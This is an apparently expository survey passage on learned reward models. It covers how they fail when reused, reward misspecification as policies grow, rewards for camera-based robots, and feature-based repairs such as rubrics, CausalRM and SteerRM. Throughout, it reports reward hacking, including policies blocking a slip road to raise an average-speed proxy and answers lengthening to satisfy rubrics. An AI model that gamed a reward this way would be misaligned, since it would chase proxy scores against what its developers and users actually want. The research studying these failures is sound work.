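If a reward model had captured what people want, a developer could freeze it and use it to train a different policy from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers trained a first policy alongside the reward model, which learned from pairs of that policy's movements labelled using the known true reward. They then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it.

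The more training the first policy had between rounds of labelling, the better it ran, but the new policies did worse. With 8 million training steps between rounds, nearly all the labelled movements were already good, whereas with 1 million they ranged from poor to good. The researchers suspect that the reward model trained on good movements never learned to guide an untrained policy. The first policy did not reveal this fault because it no longer moved like an untrained one by then.

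They also built a small world of two rooms joined by a doorway, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer one and sometimes gave places there falsely high scores. Policies trained on a single frozen reward model varied widely, and almost as many did substantially worse than the original as did better. When policies were trained on the average of five reward models, every one matched or beat the original. Averaging shrank the false peaks because the errors were independent across models, unlike the preference for lists.

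These networks were small and had no pretraining, and in the two-room world extra training for the first policy did not worsen the results. Language models don't start from random behaviour, so a developer would rarely need a reward model that can train a policy from scratch. The more relevant case is reusing a reward model to train a stronger policy, whose answers differ from those of the older policy that supplied the training pairs.

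### When the policy grows too

The evidence so far favours large reward models, but policies grow too, and a more capable policy may be better at finding what the reward model overrates. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies of increasing size on nine flawed rewards, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller policies merged, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average journey.

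In five of the nine cases, larger policies obtained more proxy reward and less true reward, and in four of these the change came suddenly at a certain size. This happened even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, including over the behaviour of the trained policy. In the other four cases, larger policies caused no such harm. For example, one proxy in the video game rewarded the player for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the larger policies survived longer and scored more points.

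*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites these results in arguing that rewards will become harder to specify as policies get better at exploiting them. The experiments support this for fixed rewards. Pan and his co-authors wrote their rewards by hand and did not change them as the policies grew by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Several of the rewards left out something important, such as the political cost of lockdowns, just as the coffee arm's designer left out the laptop. A learned reward that grows with the policy might have fewer such gaps.

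Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimise a learned reward more than a smaller one. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers. The result held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

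The 2026 experiments on creative writing cover four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with the judge fixed at 4 billion. With the answer-only judge, larger policies earned higher gold ratings throughout. With the reasoning judge, the largest policy had the highest peak rating but peaked early, at about step 130. The 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training, at around step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say their data can't confirm this.

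The two studies need not conflict. The earlier one located the peak by distance from the starting policy, and the later one by training step. A larger policy covering the same distance in fewer steps could explain the difference, but in the earlier study the larger policy moved more slowly per step. My best guess from both studies is that a larger policy does no harm when the reward model has few weaknesses within reach, and reaches them sooner when it has many.

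Whether extra parameters helped more in the policy or the judge also depended on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored higher than the reverse arrangement, 1,645 to 1,513 (averages of each run's five best ratings). With reasoning judges, the arrangement with the larger judge scored higher, 1,488 to 1,402. These comparisons don't include the compute needed to run a judge that writes out its reasoning.

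The labels in both studies did not get worse as the policy improved, because they came from fixed gold models that could label any number of answers equally well. Human labels might get worse, since people find long programs and technical arguments harder to judge than riddles and short stories. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the smooth curves may not hold for policies that can.

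The sudden changes in the traffic and epidemic simulations are a further reason not to rely on smooth curves. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could give warning by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked. They tried several detectors on five tasks, and each detector had an AUC below 0.6, not much better than guessing, on at least one task.

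## Rewards learned from images for robots

Most of the reward models described so far read text, and most of the simulated robots supplied exact positions and speeds. A robot that learns from a camera has to process far more numbers. The network for the coffee arm took in 27, whereas one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000, and a video contains many images. Nearly all of these numbers describe things that don't matter to a person judging the movement, such as the lighting, the table or the robot's own arm. The reward has to depend on the few properties that do matter, such as whether the gripper is holding a cup by its handle.

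Preference data are also much scarcer for robots than for language models, because someone has to run the robot and watch the videos. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for a single task in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, while Skywork trained its reward models on 26 million pairs.

With so few labels, shortcuts can arise by chance. Suppose the videos have 1,000 irrelevant properties, each of which favours one video or the other at random, and a person compares 20 pairs. About six of the properties will match the person's choice in at least 16 of the 20 pairs. A property that truly agrees with 80% of the person's choices would typically match about 16 pairs too. With 200 pairs, it is very unlikely that any of the 1,000 irrelevant properties would match 80% of the choices.

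### Using preferences to adjust the encoder

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, proposed spending all the preference data on the encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The reward itself then comes from demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a small pretrained vision network (ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet) and replace its last layer with a linear layer that outputs 32 numbers per image. Training changes only this layer.
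2. Ask a person to rank three videos of a robot. The best video serves as an anchor, and the second-best should be closer to it than the worst.
3. Train the layer until the distances between videos fit these rankings.
4. Reward the robot for staying close to a demonstration that the person likes, and train a policy on that reward.

The third step uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which distances replace scores:

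P(second-best is closer to the anchor) = exp(−d₂) / (exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃))

d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the anchor to the second-best and the worst video. If d₂ is 1 and d₃ is 3, the probability is 88%.

To measure the distance between two videos, the method finds the cheapest way to match their frames, a calculation known as optimal transport. The cost of matching two frames is the difference between their lists of 32 numbers. Suppose each video has two frames, with these costs:

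| | Demonstration, frame 1 | Demonstration, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot, frame 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Each frame has half the weight. Matching first with first and second with second gives a total of 0.15, and the opposite matching gives 0.85, so the distance is the smaller total, 0.15. The robot's two frames get rewards of −0.05 and −0.10. This matching ignores the order of the frames, so in principle a video of a drawer opening is at zero distance from the same video played backwards.

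### Tasks, distractors and success rates

A program stood in for the person and ranked the videos by a known reward, so the learned reward could be compared with the true one. In two simple simulated tasks, a robot pushed objects to a goal. The simulated user wanted it to avoid a forbidden zone in one task and to push two objects together, instead of one at a time, in the other. With the adjusted encoder, the robot succeeded about 80% and 60% of the time, similar to training on the true reward. A rival method, which learned from 500 demonstrations to recognise progress towards the goal, gave high rewards to robots that made progress but broke the user's rule.

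The researchers then moved to a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, and repeated the task of pushing two objects together. They also built a cluttered version with cubes and longer blocks in several colours. The user cared about the long blocks, and colour was a distractor. The table gives the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one, averaged over 100 videos:

| Source of the reward | Two objects | Clutter |
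|---|---|---|
| Encoder adjusted with 150 rankings | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Reward model trained directly on the 150 rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Same encoder as the first row, unadjusted | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| R3M, pretrained on first-person video | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| MVP, pretrained on first-person video | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| MVP, trained further on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Policies trained with the adjusted encoder succeeded about 70% of the time with two objects and 65% in the clutter, again close to policies trained with the true reward. None of the others got much above 10%.

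The first and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same pretrained network, reward formula and ten demonstrations. Training one linear layer on 150 rankings to reweight the features of this small encoder was enough to make the reward useful, so these tasks didn't need a larger one. The ImageNet network must therefore have contained the needed information about the objects, but distances between its raw outputs mostly reflected other things. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a linear map improved agreement with people's judgements of similarity.

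The comparison with the directly trained reward model is less fair, because that model did not have the ten demonstrations. Its internal activity responded more to the robot arm and the background than to the objects. Doubling its data to 300 rankings shifted the activity slightly towards the objects and improved the policy, but the paper still reports a 75% lead for the adjusted encoder, which used half the data. The adjusted encoder's success rate fell gradually with fewer rankings, from about 70% with 150 to 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

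The adjusted encoder also worked on a robot it had not been trained on. Tian and colleagues collected the rankings on videos of the Franka arm and used the resulting reward to train a Kuka arm, which has a different shape. The correlation with the true reward fell to 0.47, but the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In one of the simple tasks, a reward learned from a short stick-shaped robot evidently did not depend on that robot's appearance. A longer robot trained with the same reward succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short one, because the longer robot is better at keeping objects together.

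All of this took place in simulation, and the policies received exact positions even though the reward used images. The 2024 paper removed both limits, with a real Franka arm, real preferences and policies that worked from cameras. The robot had to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, lift a bag of chips by its edge so as not to crush them, and place a fork gently in a bowl without touching the tines. The researchers first trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of each task, performed in various ways. The user then ranked 20 sets of videos, and the researchers used the resulting reward to produce 200 further rankings automatically. They adjusted the policy to these rankings by direct preference optimisation. The user judged the result in 15 new arrangements of each task, and the table gives the share the user approved of:

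| Policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Adjusted encoder, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward model, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward model, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand, no reward model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be chance. But the adjusted encoder matched, on average, the results from five times as many human rankings. The direct reward model nearly caught up on the cup task once it had three times the data, which fits the idea that it had been failing for lack of data. The policy put little optimisation pressure on the reward here, since it learned from 200 fixed rankings and never searched for new ways to score highly.

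Both papers used encoders that are small by 2026 standards and needed new rankings for every task. Later work has moved towards large general-purpose models that take the task as a written instruction. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) lists *Robometer* among these models, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) is another attempt to generate rewards while the robot learns.

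### Describing the goal in a sentence

The case for scale in robotics goes back to *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023), which used CLIP to compute rewards without any preference data. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. The reward was the cosine similarity between the vectors for the camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

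A simulated humanoid learned five of the eight poses the researchers tried, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded at each of the five in all 100 attempts, where success meant holding the pose for at least half the time. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" stayed at zero. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't tell the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. One of the researchers was the only rater. Still, the five successes are evidence that a reward can remain accurate under optimisation, because a person checked the poses the policy found while searching for high scores. These poses were easy in one respect, because the original method trained the robot for static tasks, as *MVR* (2026) notes, and a single image is enough to show whether a robot is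 kneeling.

The reward from CLIP depended heavily on how the scene looked. With the simulator's standard colours, the robot learned to kneel 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, training failed completely until the researchers drew the hill and the car more realistically. CLIP recognised the same concept reliably only in images that resembled its training data.

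To test scale, the researchers compared four CLIP models on the kneeling task. They had people label images as kneeling or not and measured how far each reward was from the labels:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

ρ is the correlation between reward and label, so the distance is 0 for perfect agreement and 0.71 for none. It fell steadily as the models grew. The success of the trained policies did not improve steadily. It was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest one then publicly available. A reward that is mostly right may still produce no kneeling if some other pose scores slightly higher.

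This is the strongest result for scale in robot rewards, but it comes from one pose and two training runs per model. The smallest model also differed from the others in architecture and training data. The larger models used more training compute, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of scale made the difference.

### General-purpose robot reward models

By 2026 researchers could test much larger models on videos of real robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave 22 vision-language models each video with its instruction and had them rate the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The 2,831 test videos covered 14 types of robot, and a person had checked the reference rating for each video. A model's error is the average distance between its ratings and the reference ratings. If the five ratings were equally common, a model that always answered 3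 would have an error of 1.2.

Alibaba's Qwen models come in several sizes, and Lee and colleagues also trained two of them on about 45,000 rated robot videos:

| Model | Parameters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 0.89 |
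| Qwen3-VL | 30 billion | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on robot videos | 4 billion | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on robot videos | 8 billion | 0.67 |

Increasing model size reduced error a lot among the small models and less among the larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter model with robot training had the lowest error of all 22 models, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini (0.69), GPT-5 (0.81) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (0.85). The benchmark may favor GPT-5 mini, because the researchers used that model to check the ratings before people did, and the human checkers saw its reasoning. It may also favor the researchers' own models, which learned from ratings produced in the same way. On 1,000 videos that human evaluators had rated independently, the 8-billion-parameter model with robot training still had the lowest error, but its lead over the version without that training was smaller (0.77 against 0.85).

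The content of the training data mattered more than doubling the model's size. Most public robot videos show successful demonstrations, so they contain few failures for a reward model to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot". Without these added failures, robot training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's error from 1.03 to 1.45.

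A shortcut probably explains this. Without the added failures, all the failed attempts in the training data came from one robot platform, and all videos from other sources had the top rating. A model could therefore fit much of the data by recognising the setting and ignoring what the robot did. On the platform with real failures, the model trained without the added failures did almost as well as the one trained on everything (0.80 against 0.81).

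The ratings from these models also cover less than Tian and colleagues measured, since they concern only whether the final state satisfies the instruction. A robot that lifts a bag of chips and crushes them could still get a 5 unless the instruction mentioned the chips' condition. Rocamonde and co-authors warned of this too, and they expect the problem to grow with more complex tasks, because a short description leaves out more of what the person wants.

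### New scenes, robots and camera views

All 22 models had an error of at least 1 on videos of a two-armed robot reaching for or unfolding a towel, filmed from the robot's own viewpoint. GPT-5's average error was 1.37 on these videos and 0.28 on one set of household tasks. The viewpoint alone can't explain the high errors, because the trained 8-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.47 on another set filmed from the robot's viewpoint. The sets differ in robot, task and camera, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

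Training on robot data even made the models worse on some scenes. On the household set, where GPT-5 did well, error rose from 0.70 to 1.20 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 1.93 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Both also got worse on the towel videos. The household set has only 60 test videos, but such a large rise in both models is unlikely to be chance. Lee and colleagues kept the test instructions separate from the training instructions, but the same robots could appear in both. The results are therefore better evidence about new tasks than about new robots, and an unfamiliar robot might be harder still.

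The researchers then trained a real arm on two tasks, using ratings from the 8-billion-parameter model, from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a model built for robotics) or from a person:

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

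Each figure comes from 20 trials. Gemini's average error on the benchmark was 0.91, so a difference of a quarter of a rating point accompanied a very large difference in what the robot learned. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it. Accuracy was less predictive for Raychev and colleagues' story judges, perhaps because they were of two different kinds, whereas the simulated robot results compare versions of a single model. The real-robot training runs were also short, at 6,000 control steps, or about 86 full-length attempts, which gave the policy little time to find weaknesses in the reward.

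### Rewarding the look of success

Gemini's mistakes on these two tasks show how a reward can go wrong. In one attempt at the drawer, the gripper missed the handle and ended up beside it with the drawer still shut, but Gemini rated the attempt 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, and Gemini rated it 2. In an attempt with the toy monkey, the gripper was still holding the toy above the towel when the video ended, and Gemini rated that 5 as well.

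Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the same videos. It correctly named the drawer, the handle and even the label on a can in the background. But its description of the failed attempt had the gripper closing on the handle and pulling the box, which the video does not clearly show. Its description of the successful attempt stopped with the gripper about to grasp. The researchers suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. Videos of a gripper lined up with a handle usually end with an open drawer, so the model may be using the gripper's approach as a shortcut for judging success.

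If hovering above the towel earns the same reward as putting the monkey down, the policy gets no extra reward for letting go. That may partly explain why the success rate on the monkey task barely changed with Gemini's ratings, although three examples are too few to establish it. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had a similar fault, but only because the reward model's input didn't include the food. Here the towel and the monkey were both in view, and the model still didn't detect the gap between them.

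### Scarce data or missing features

The robot and language evidence agree that well-chosen labeled data matters. Adding failures to the training videos improved a small robot model more than doubling its size did, and curated preference pairs similarly helped Skywork's language reward models. In both fields, larger models are usually better, but the gains shrink or disappear within some model families. Training on unbalanced examples can also teach a model a shortcut that it relied on less before training.

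Pretrained models supply the needed features more readily for language than for robot video. Even small language models represent simple word meanings well. In a robot video, success may depend on a brief contact or a few centimetres of movement, and some of the largest commercial models still get these details wrong. Pretraining on captioned images probably teaches a model less about them, since few captions mention whether a gripper has let go.

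Scarce data accounts for most of the failures that Tian and colleagues observed. One linear layer was enough to extract the right features from a small network, and more rankings helped the direct reward model. Scarce data also accounts for some of the errors in the 2026 benchmark. When Lee and colleagues froze the image-processing part of the 8-billion-parameter model and trained only the layers after it, the model's error fell by a quarter. The frozen part must already have carried useful information that the model did not use before this training.

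The kneeling result suggests the opposite, because the method used no task-specific labels and only the largest CLIP model produced a reward that worked. More preference data might also have helped the smaller models, but the largest worked without any. On this evidence, scarce data is probably the main obstacle when a still image shows what matters, such as which object is where. When success depends on contact or timing, the representation is more likely to be the problem, and extra preference data would then help only if training also changed the layers that process the video.

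## Putting chosen features back into large reward models

The designer of the coffee arm had to name each feature and write the formula that measured it. A developer with a large pretrained model can instead describe a feature in a sentence, or show it with a few hundred examples, and have the model measure it. The developer and the model each contribute part of the feature, and optimists and critics of scale disagree about which contribution matters more.

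### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might write "tells the user to call an ambulance", worth five points, and "asks how long the pain has lasted", worth two. A language model acting as judge decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion. A program then combines the verdicts into one number, the reward for reinforcement learning. The common approach is to add up the points for the criteria that the answer meets (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*).

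The reward has the same formula as the coffee arm's, r = w · f(x). The designer chooses the criteria and the points w for each. The pretrained model computes f, because f has to detect advice to call an ambulance in any wording.

Yazdani and co-authors replace the sum with a model from exam design:

P(answer meets criterion j) = sigmoid(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

θ is the quality of the answer, bⱼ is how hard the criterion is to meet, and aⱼ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward depends on the quality that the pattern of verdicts points to, so a criterion that good and bad answers meet equally often counts for almost nothing. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the average rubric score on four datasets by 1.7 points over a standard reinforcement learning method. It assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality.

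A language model can also write the rubric. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the model that writes it earns +1 when the resulting scores agree with the human preference and −1 when they don't, with a small bonus for the shortest rubric that agrees. People can read the resulting features, but the features are still selected to match preference labels. If labellers favour long answers, a criterion like "covers the topic in detail" will be kept whether or not detail helps.

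Gains from rubrics are hard to compare with gains from end-to-end reward models. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The researchers trained a policy on four fifths of the prompts, and its average score on the remaining 81 rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But the baseline was the untrained policy, and they also used those 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The *Skill-RM* judge, which applies explicit criteria, allows a more direct comparison. It did about as well as Skywork's smaller end-to-end model. The two differ in size and training data, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

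### Separate scores for separate attributes

A reward model can output several scores, and the developer can choose which ones to use to train the policy. ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, has one scoring layer for quality and another for length. Training makes the two scores together predict the labels while keeping the quality score uncorrelated with length. Only the quality score is used to train the policy. The developer has to name the shortcut and provide a way to measure it, which for length is a word count. The pretrained model supplies everything that goes into "quality".

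Keeping the quality score uncorrelated with length can overcorrect. In the earlier example, where the longer answer is correct in five pairs out of six, a score that rewards only correctness would violate the constraint. To satisfy it, the score has to penalise length with a weight two thirds as large as its weight on correctness.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ODIN with a standard reward model on mathematics, building both on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. ODIN raised accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8% on problems like those used in training and from 83.0% to 83.2% on other datasets. The second gain is smaller than the variation between training runs.

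### Training against shortcuts

A developer can also change the reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers that contained the unwanted feature. RRM adds pairs that break the link between a shortcut and the label, including some marked as ties. The developer decides which differences should not matter, and the examples come from language models or existing answers.

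Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, specify what a good answer should have instead of what it should lack. Their method, CARP, starts from the idea that a reader of a good answer could work out the question:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models.
2. Convert each answer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features with only a few active at once. Train a linear map that reconstructs the prompt's representation from this list. The four answers differ in style, so style is little help in reconstructing the prompt.
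3. Record the reconstruction error s for each answer. A low error means that the answer closely reflects its prompt.
4. Train the reward model with the errors added to the usual loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

Suppose fitting the labels requires the chosen answer to lead by 1, and the added term is −0.5 because that answer reflects its prompt better. The reward model must then score the chosen answer 1.5 higher than the rejected one, so it learns a bonus for answering the question.

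The map preferred an original answer to a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It could not predict which of two answers people had preferred (48.7%), so its signal is largely separate from the labels. Lu and co-authors then trained reward models of two sizes on 70,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
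|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 75.5% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 74.5% | 86.8% |

The researchers report the best value of k at each size, which probably makes CARP look slightly better than it is. Both methods also lost accuracy on safety questions, from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger CARP model and to 81.0% for RRM. A refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, but it reflects the prompt poorly. A chosen feature can therefore be wrong for a whole class of cases, as a feature listed by a designer could.

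CausalRM, a method from Yang and colleagues, requires the designer only to divide the hidden state into two parts, not to name any shortcut. The scoring layer receives one part, which has 128 numbers, but not the other, which has 512. A decoder must reconstruct the hidden state from both parts, so that both have to carry information. A second scoring layer is trained to predict preferences from the 512-number part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail.

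At 7 billion parameters, CausalRM was 70.1% accurate on familiar mathematics problems and 85.6% accurate on other mathematics datasets, 2.2 and 2.6 points higher than the standard reward model. The gains were larger for policies trained on these rewards. The policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar problems and 89.6% of the others, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for the policy trained with the standard model.

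The researchers also tested directly whether the models' scores depended on correctness, by changing only the final answer in a solution. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the standard model's score fell in 65% of cases and CausalRM's in 86%.

It is less clear why the method works. A shortcut that predicts the labels helps the scoring layer just as a human-relevant feature does, and the penalty on the second layer drives predictive features out of the part that the score ignores, so neither the scoring layer nor the penalty keeps a predictive shortcut out of the score. The paper's proof that the method recovers the right features assumes several environments in which the shortcuts vary and a representation that stays the same across them, but the training loss has no term for environments. Much of the benefit may come from the limit on how much information the 128 numbers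 can carry. Without the limits on both parts, average accuracy fell by about 10 points.

### Switching off internal features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, edit a finished reward model without retraining it. They use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini first wrote 500 answers with markdown and the same answers without it. Sun and co-authors ran both versions through the reward model and looked for features that were consistently more active with markdown, scoring each by its average difference divided by its variance. They kept the top ten. Whenever the reward model scores a new answer, a program sets these ten to zero and converts the list back into a hidden state:

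h′ = decode(encode(h), with the ten features set to 0)

The designer supplies the contrast between markdown and plain text, and the pretrained model supplies features that already separate the two.

Switching off formatting raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the easy pairs and 1.0 on the normal ones, so the overall average barely changed. Ai2's Tulu 3 gained the most on the hard pairs, rising from 33.9% to 44.2%. Skywork's curated labels improved a Llama model of the same size far more, so switching off formatting achieves only a small part of the gain possible with better labels.

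Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse features are essential, because a simpler edit reduced accuracy to near chance. That edit subtracted the average difference between markdown and plain answers from every hidden state, including those of answers with no markdown. Fein and colleagues removed only the part of each hidden state along a shortcut's direction, which barely changed general accuracy. Sun and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that their crude edit fails, but not that an autoencoder is necessary.

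The method is also limited because the autoencoders reconstruct the reward model's activity well only in its first ten layers. Preference training seems to have changed the later layers too much. Most of the formatting features are in layers 1 to 3, but a feature such as "agrees with a false claim" probably forms in later layers, where the autoencoders no longer fit. Not every model uses the shared features in the same way. Tulu 3's accuracy on easy pairs dropped from 91.9% to 54.2% when the researchers applied the ten features found in a Skywork model.

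### When one shortcut replaces another

All these methods act on particular features, and a policy may respond by exploiting others. *Reward Bias Substitution*, several of whose authors also worked on *One Bias After Another*, is a study of this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines a reward model's reliance on a feature as its weight when a weighted sum of features is fitted to the scores on a fixed set of test answers. The standard repair subtracts the unwanted part:

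r′ = r − g₁φ₁

Here φ₁ is the feature, such as length, and g₁ is its fitted weight. On the test answers, the repaired reward no longer relies on length and relies on everything else as much as before. It passes a test on those answers by construction.

The policy produces different answers. In the training objective that the researchers study, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where a larger β keeps it closer to its starting point. If the features of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, training shifts the average of feature j by

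(1/β) · Σₖ cov(j, k) · gₖ

Subtracting the length term therefore changes the average confidence of the answers by −cov(confidence, length) · g/β, where g is the weight on length. Suppose longer answers hedge more, so the covariance is −0.4. If g = 0.5 and β = 1, subtracting the length term raises average confidence by 0.2, even if the reward model gives confidence no weight.

Removing the weight on length can also raise confidence when the two features are independent, if the developer trains the policy until it reaches a set KL divergence from its starting point. For example, if both features have a variance of 1, the weights are 0.8 on length and 0.6 on confidence, and the KL divergence is 2, the policy raises length by 1.6 and confidence by 1.2. Without the weight on length, it raises confidence by 2.0 at the same divergence.

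A repair can also lower quality without shifting any other shortcut, because length carries some real information about quality. The researchers sort the outcomes by what happens to the true reward and to the other shortcuts:

| True reward | Other shortcuts unchanged | Another shortcut shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
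| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

One proof shows that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, even one with access to the true reward, can distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. In the proof, the reward model, the repair and the test answers stay fixed, and four different starting policies produce the four outcomes. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 both give scores of this kind. A second proof shows that the four outcomes can be distinguished by measuring the true reward and the other shortcuts on the answers of policies trained before and after the repair.

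To see substitution happen, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on the strong 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for each token. They ran each of three penalty strengths with four random seeds:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence that the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
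| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the fall in trivia accuracy. It is less clear that higher confidence was the reason, since confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of the fall may be due to overcorrection. Fein and colleagues had already found that this reward model gives lower scores to wordy mathematics solutions, so the penalty may have pushed against a bias the model didn't have.

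A retest of an existing length correction is closer to ordinary practice. The correction estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across the pooled answers to all prompts. Within single prompts, however, all four of the strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to one prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects it. The quality of the chosen answers fell in some tests and rose in others.

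The researchers also reviewed 30 published repairs. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the policy's answers, but the published evidence does not show whether other shortcuts shifted. The remaining 13 include no measurement of the trained policy's true reward. Substitution could therefore have gone unnoticed, but the review does not show that it was common.

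### Longer answers under rubric rewards

Rubrics create their own incentive to write longer answers. If a rubric has ten criteria worth a point each, and each requires something to be present, a policy can gain a point by adding a paragraph and seldom loses one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on a set of health questions. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to meeting those that require something to be absent. The paper describes this as a correlation without claiming a cause, and adds that longer answers make more claims, each of which might be false.

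Answer length doesn't grow in the same way under other designs. Answers became 33% shorter in *Autorubric*'s experiment. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training reduced the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, though the researchers warn that a model can still exploit shortcuts with short answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), rewarding only the final result shrank the answers almost to nothing, while a rubric reward without a length penalty made them grow without limit.

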